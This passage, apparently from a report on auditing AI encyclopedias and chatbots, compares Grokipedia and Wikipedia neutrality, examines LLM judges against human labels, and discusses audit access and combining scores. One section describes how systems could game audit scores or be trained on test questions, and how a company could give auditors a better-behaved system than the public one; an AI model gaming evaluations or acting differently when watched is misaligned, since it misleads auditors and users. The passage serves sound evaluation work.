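| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 points |
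| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 5.5 points |

The judges differ widely on how many articles are neutral, but all four put Wikipedia ahead. This supports the conclusion that Wikipedia's articles on these politicians were more neutral than Grokipedia's, at least by the standards these models apply. Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap, which could mean that it rated text from a Grok model more leniently, or just that it was less sensitive to differences in general.

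The ratings don't show how many of the articles are biased, because they depend more on the choice of judges than on the choice of encyclopedia. The published figures, 39 percent for Grokipedia and 29.7 percent for Wikipedia, are averages over the four judges. Without Claude they would be about 24 and 18 percent, and with Claude alone about 85 and 65 percent.

The size of the gap isn't reliable either, because it depends on where a judge draws the line. Suppose we could measure the slant of ten articles from each encyclopedia on a scale from 0 to 10:

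Wikipedia: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8

Grokipedia: 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9

A strict judge that accepts a slant of up to 2 as neutral would pass four Wikipedia articles and one Grokipedia article, a gap of 30 percentage points. A lenient judge that accepts up to 6 would pass nine and eight, a gap of 10 percentage points. Both judges measure every article's slant correctly and rank the encyclopedias the same way. A headline figure such as "30 points more neutral" would therefore depend as much on the judge's threshold as on the articles.

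The judges' agreement about the encyclopedias does not extend to single articles. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24 percent of the articles, although their ratings were within one step of each other for 88 percent. One step can be the difference between "neutral" and "somewhat biased", so one judge's rating is not enough to label a particular biography as biased. Exact agreement was also much lower for Grokipedia's articles (14 percent) than for Wikipedia's (34 percent). Each judge rated each article only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would appear even if one judge rated the same article twice.

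An auditor can reduce these problems by using several judges, publishing each one's results and relying mainly on comparisons that all of them support. This doesn't help if all the judges share a mistake, which only a check against human judgments can reveal.

### Do LLM judges agree with people?

The most detailed recent check comes from Wilde and colleagues at Forum AI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They interviewed senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess political information, and wrote rules based on the answers. Specialists then used these rules to label examples, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers adjusted the instructions of LLM judges until they applied the rules much as the experts had, then tested the judges on new examples.

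The table gives two figures for each task. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the specialists agreed with each other before anyone settled their disagreements (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). F1 measures how well a judge's labels matched the final human labels. It combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged here over the possible labels.

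| Task | Agreement between specialists (alpha) | Judge against final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Does a state control this outlet? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Is this claim true? | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Is this response neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Does it lean left or right? | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The specialists agreed much more about neutrality than about facts. Most of their disagreements over facts were about how strictly to judge a claim. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and people can reasonably differ over how much evidence "most" requires. For neutrality, the specialists had a flowchart showing which rules to apply to each kind of question. The high agreement shows that people and models can follow the flowchart consistently, but it doesn't show that the flowchart defines neutrality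 well. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are debatable.

The judge of facts matched the experts' labels on 74 percent of the test claims. Its mistakes were mostly to mark as false claims that the experts had accepted, which implies that it rejected roughly a quarter of the claims they considered true. Yet in the comparison of the four models, it marked only about 1 to 4 percent of all claims as false. The test claims were presumably much harder than ordinary ones, so we can't use the test to work out how far to correct the published error rates.

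Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may also have been correct. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked as false and the experts as true. In 60 percent of them, the judge was right, or the claim was ambiguous or had a technical fault. For example, one response said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of an encyclopedia's statements are false, and a judge catches all of them but also rejects 3 percent of the true ones. It will flag about 4.9 percent of the statements, and 60 percent of its flags will be wrong. A judge good enough to compare two systems might still be useless for making a list of corrections.

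A judge and a system can also share mistakes. NewsBench's fact judge ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 also scored best on facts, by a wide margin. If GPT-5.5 gets a fact wrong, a judge built on it may make the same mistake and mark the answer correct. The judge could search the web, which should reduce this problem, and GPT-5.5 may have been the most accurate system. But the agreement figures combine responses from several model families, so they can't rule out that the judge graded its own family more leniently. An auditor could check this by running a second judge built on another developer's model.

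Results also depend on whose judgement the researchers use. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) tested whether older models could recognise edits that Wikipedia's editors had made for neutrality. With the best prompt, the models were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They relied heavily on simple signs such as very subjective adjectives. When asked to make a text neutral, they usually removed the words the editors had removed, but they also made many other changes and, unlike the editors, added more than they took out. Crowd workers nevertheless preferred the models' versions to the editors'.

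The models edited too much by the editors' standard but better than the editors by the crowd workers' standard. The contrast with NewsBench's score of 0.85 for neutrality partly reflects two years of progress in AI, but the tasks also differed. The older models had to guess what a diverse group of volunteers would object to, while the newer judge had detailed rules and had been adjusted several times. A judge that works well with Forum AI's rules could do badly with Wikipedia's, so people checking an audit should use the audit's own definition of neutrality.

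### How quickly do results go out of date?

Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia's articles on politicians lost more than half their text between versions 0.1 and 0.2. A cut of that size could change coverage, the number of references and the share of sentences that praise someone. Findings about version 0.1 therefore describe Grokipedia as it was in late 2025, and only new measurements would show whether they still hold.

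A version number isn't precise enough either. Version 0.2 dates from November 2025, but Vlahos and colleagues copied its articles on 26 March 2026, 12 days after the apparent mass rewrite that DiResta and Robertson detected. The cuts may have come with the new version or with the rewrite. Auditors should record the exact date they copied the articles, because two researchers could both report results for "version 0.2" after studying very different texts.

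Batzdorfer and Tölkes copied their 1,387 city articles on 30 October and 8 December 2025, before and after Grokipedia's update to version 0.2. They measured how much the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on each city differed in meaning. On average, Grokipedia's articles moved closer to Wikipedia's.

But some articles moved the other way. In October, 174 of the Grokipedia articles carried the notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and in December none did. The articles that lost the notice differed from Wikipedia significantly more than those that had never carried it. Grok had probably replaced copied text with new text. An auditor who looked only at the average would have reported that Grokipedia was becoming more like Wikipedia and missed that it had stopped using Wikipedia's text for these cities. Auditors could also no longer use the notice to identify copied pages.

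The study's finding that the notice disappeared doesn't depend on its finer results, which are less trustworthy. Batzdorfer and Tölkes emphasise that the articles shifted in a consistent direction, but that direction changed from −112 to +156 degrees when they altered a technical setting. They also write that cities with longer Wikipedia articles differed more between the encyclopedias, but their comparison across cities shows no such relationship. The figure they cite comes from changes in length over time. That analysis lists 1,782 changes, although 1,387 cities on two dates can produce at most 1,387.

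Some results hold from one version to the next. Koch and Posztos found nearly the same shifts in political lean for Republicans and Democrats before and after the March rewrite. Repeating a measurement is the only way to tell whether a property lasts.

How often an audit should be repeated depends on what can go wrong between audits. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) appeared on 6 August, more than three months after the freeze on edits began. A monthly check of a few hundred pages would have found the freeze much sooner, while a yearly audit might have missed it.

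### What access do outsiders need?

Auditors currently have to collect much of their material through interfaces that companies built for ordinary users. Reddit has an official way to download threads but not the AI answers, so Goyal and colleagues used an automated browser and recorded the data that Reddit sent to the page. Grokipedia has no official way to download its articles, so Vlahos and colleagues had to guess their addresses from politicians' names and Wikipedia titles. Huang and colleagues sent their Google searches through a commercial service from a single location in Illinois. They couldn't download some of the cited pages, for example because of paywalls. Any of these projects could have failed if the company had redesigned its site or blocked automated visits.

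These methods also show only the end of the process. An auditor can see which pages an answer cites but usually not which other pages the search returned. To tell a failure of the search from a choice by the model, auditors would need:

- a list of the pages that each search retrieved, including those the model didn't use
- the version of the model and its instructions
- a permanent record of changes to stored articles
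- permission to repeat queries and download articles in bulk

Batzdorfer and Tölkes also call for continuous access to AI encyclopedias, and for data that other researchers can find and reuse.

A test copy of the system that lets the auditor supply the corpus would be even more useful. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers is more likely to select formal comments, but they couldn't change a comment's style without changing anything else in the discussion. With a test copy, they could submit the same thread twice, changing only whether one comment gives its advice in casual or formal language. Any consistent difference in selection would then be an effect of style.

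Companies have some legitimate reasons to limit access, such as users' privacy and the cost of answering thousands of queries. They could share retrieval records only with approved researchers, and only for test queries. But a company could give auditors a better-behaved system than the one the public uses. Auditors should therefore send some of the same questions through the ordinary website and compare the answers.

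### Could developers optimise for the scores?

A system could easily improve any single score without improving the text. It could raise its accuracy by writing fewer and safer sentences, or the average coverage of its sources by citing two pages instead of five. It could raise its conflict preservation score by reporting every dispute as open, even settled questions such as whether the Earth is flat. It could lower its praise score by adding ten dull sentences to a flattering introduction, and it could add references even more easily.

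Several of these tricks would lower another score. Shorter answers would cover less of the corpus, and a system that reports every dispute as open would score badly on settled ones. Running all the measures on the same texts would reveal these losses, which an auditor who measured only accuracy would miss. The padded introduction would still go undetected unless the auditor also counted the sentences that praise someone.

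Developers can also train a model on the test questions. Wilde and colleagues replace roughly 500 of their prompts every month, which makes this harder and keeps the test up to date. Almost half of their prompts come from real online discussions, which should also make it harder for a model to recognise them as a test. They also keep their full neutrality flowcharts secret. This may prevent some gaming, but it also stops outsiders from checking the rules and developers with bad scores from seeing exactly what the judge objected to. It would probably be better to publish the rules and the old questions and keep only the next set secret.

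Optimising for an audit score can be legitimate. If a developer trains a model to attribute open disputes because an audit measures this, readers get better answers. But a score can also improve without the text improving, so people should keep reading a sample of the answers even after the judge has passed its tests.

### Why not combine the scores?

The NewsBench results from May 2026 show why a single number, though convenient for a headline or a purchasing decision, would mislead. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed the neutrality test, the percentage with no false claims, and the average quality of the cited sources out of 100. NewsBench doesn't calculate the average in the last column.

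| Model | Neutral | No false claims | Source quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 74.8 | 91.1 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 75.4 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 81.5 | 74.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 73.7 | 67.0 |

ChatGPT comes first if all three scores count equally. If neutrality counts double, Gemini overtakes it, and if we drop the score for false claims, Claude comes first. The models' answers are the same each time, so the winner depends largely on the evaluator's choice of weights. The average also doesn't show that Claude cited the best sources but made a false claim in about four in ten responses. Wilde and colleagues conclude that evaluators should keep source quality and factual accuracy separate.

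The six measures in a fuller audit would be even harder to combine, because they use different units and several have no agreed ideal value. Full accuracy is clearly good, but covering every fact in the corpus would make an answer unreadable, and the right amount of praise depends on the person. Users' needs also differ. A student checking a date mainly needs accuracy, while a patient choosing between two treatments also needs to know where doctors disagree.
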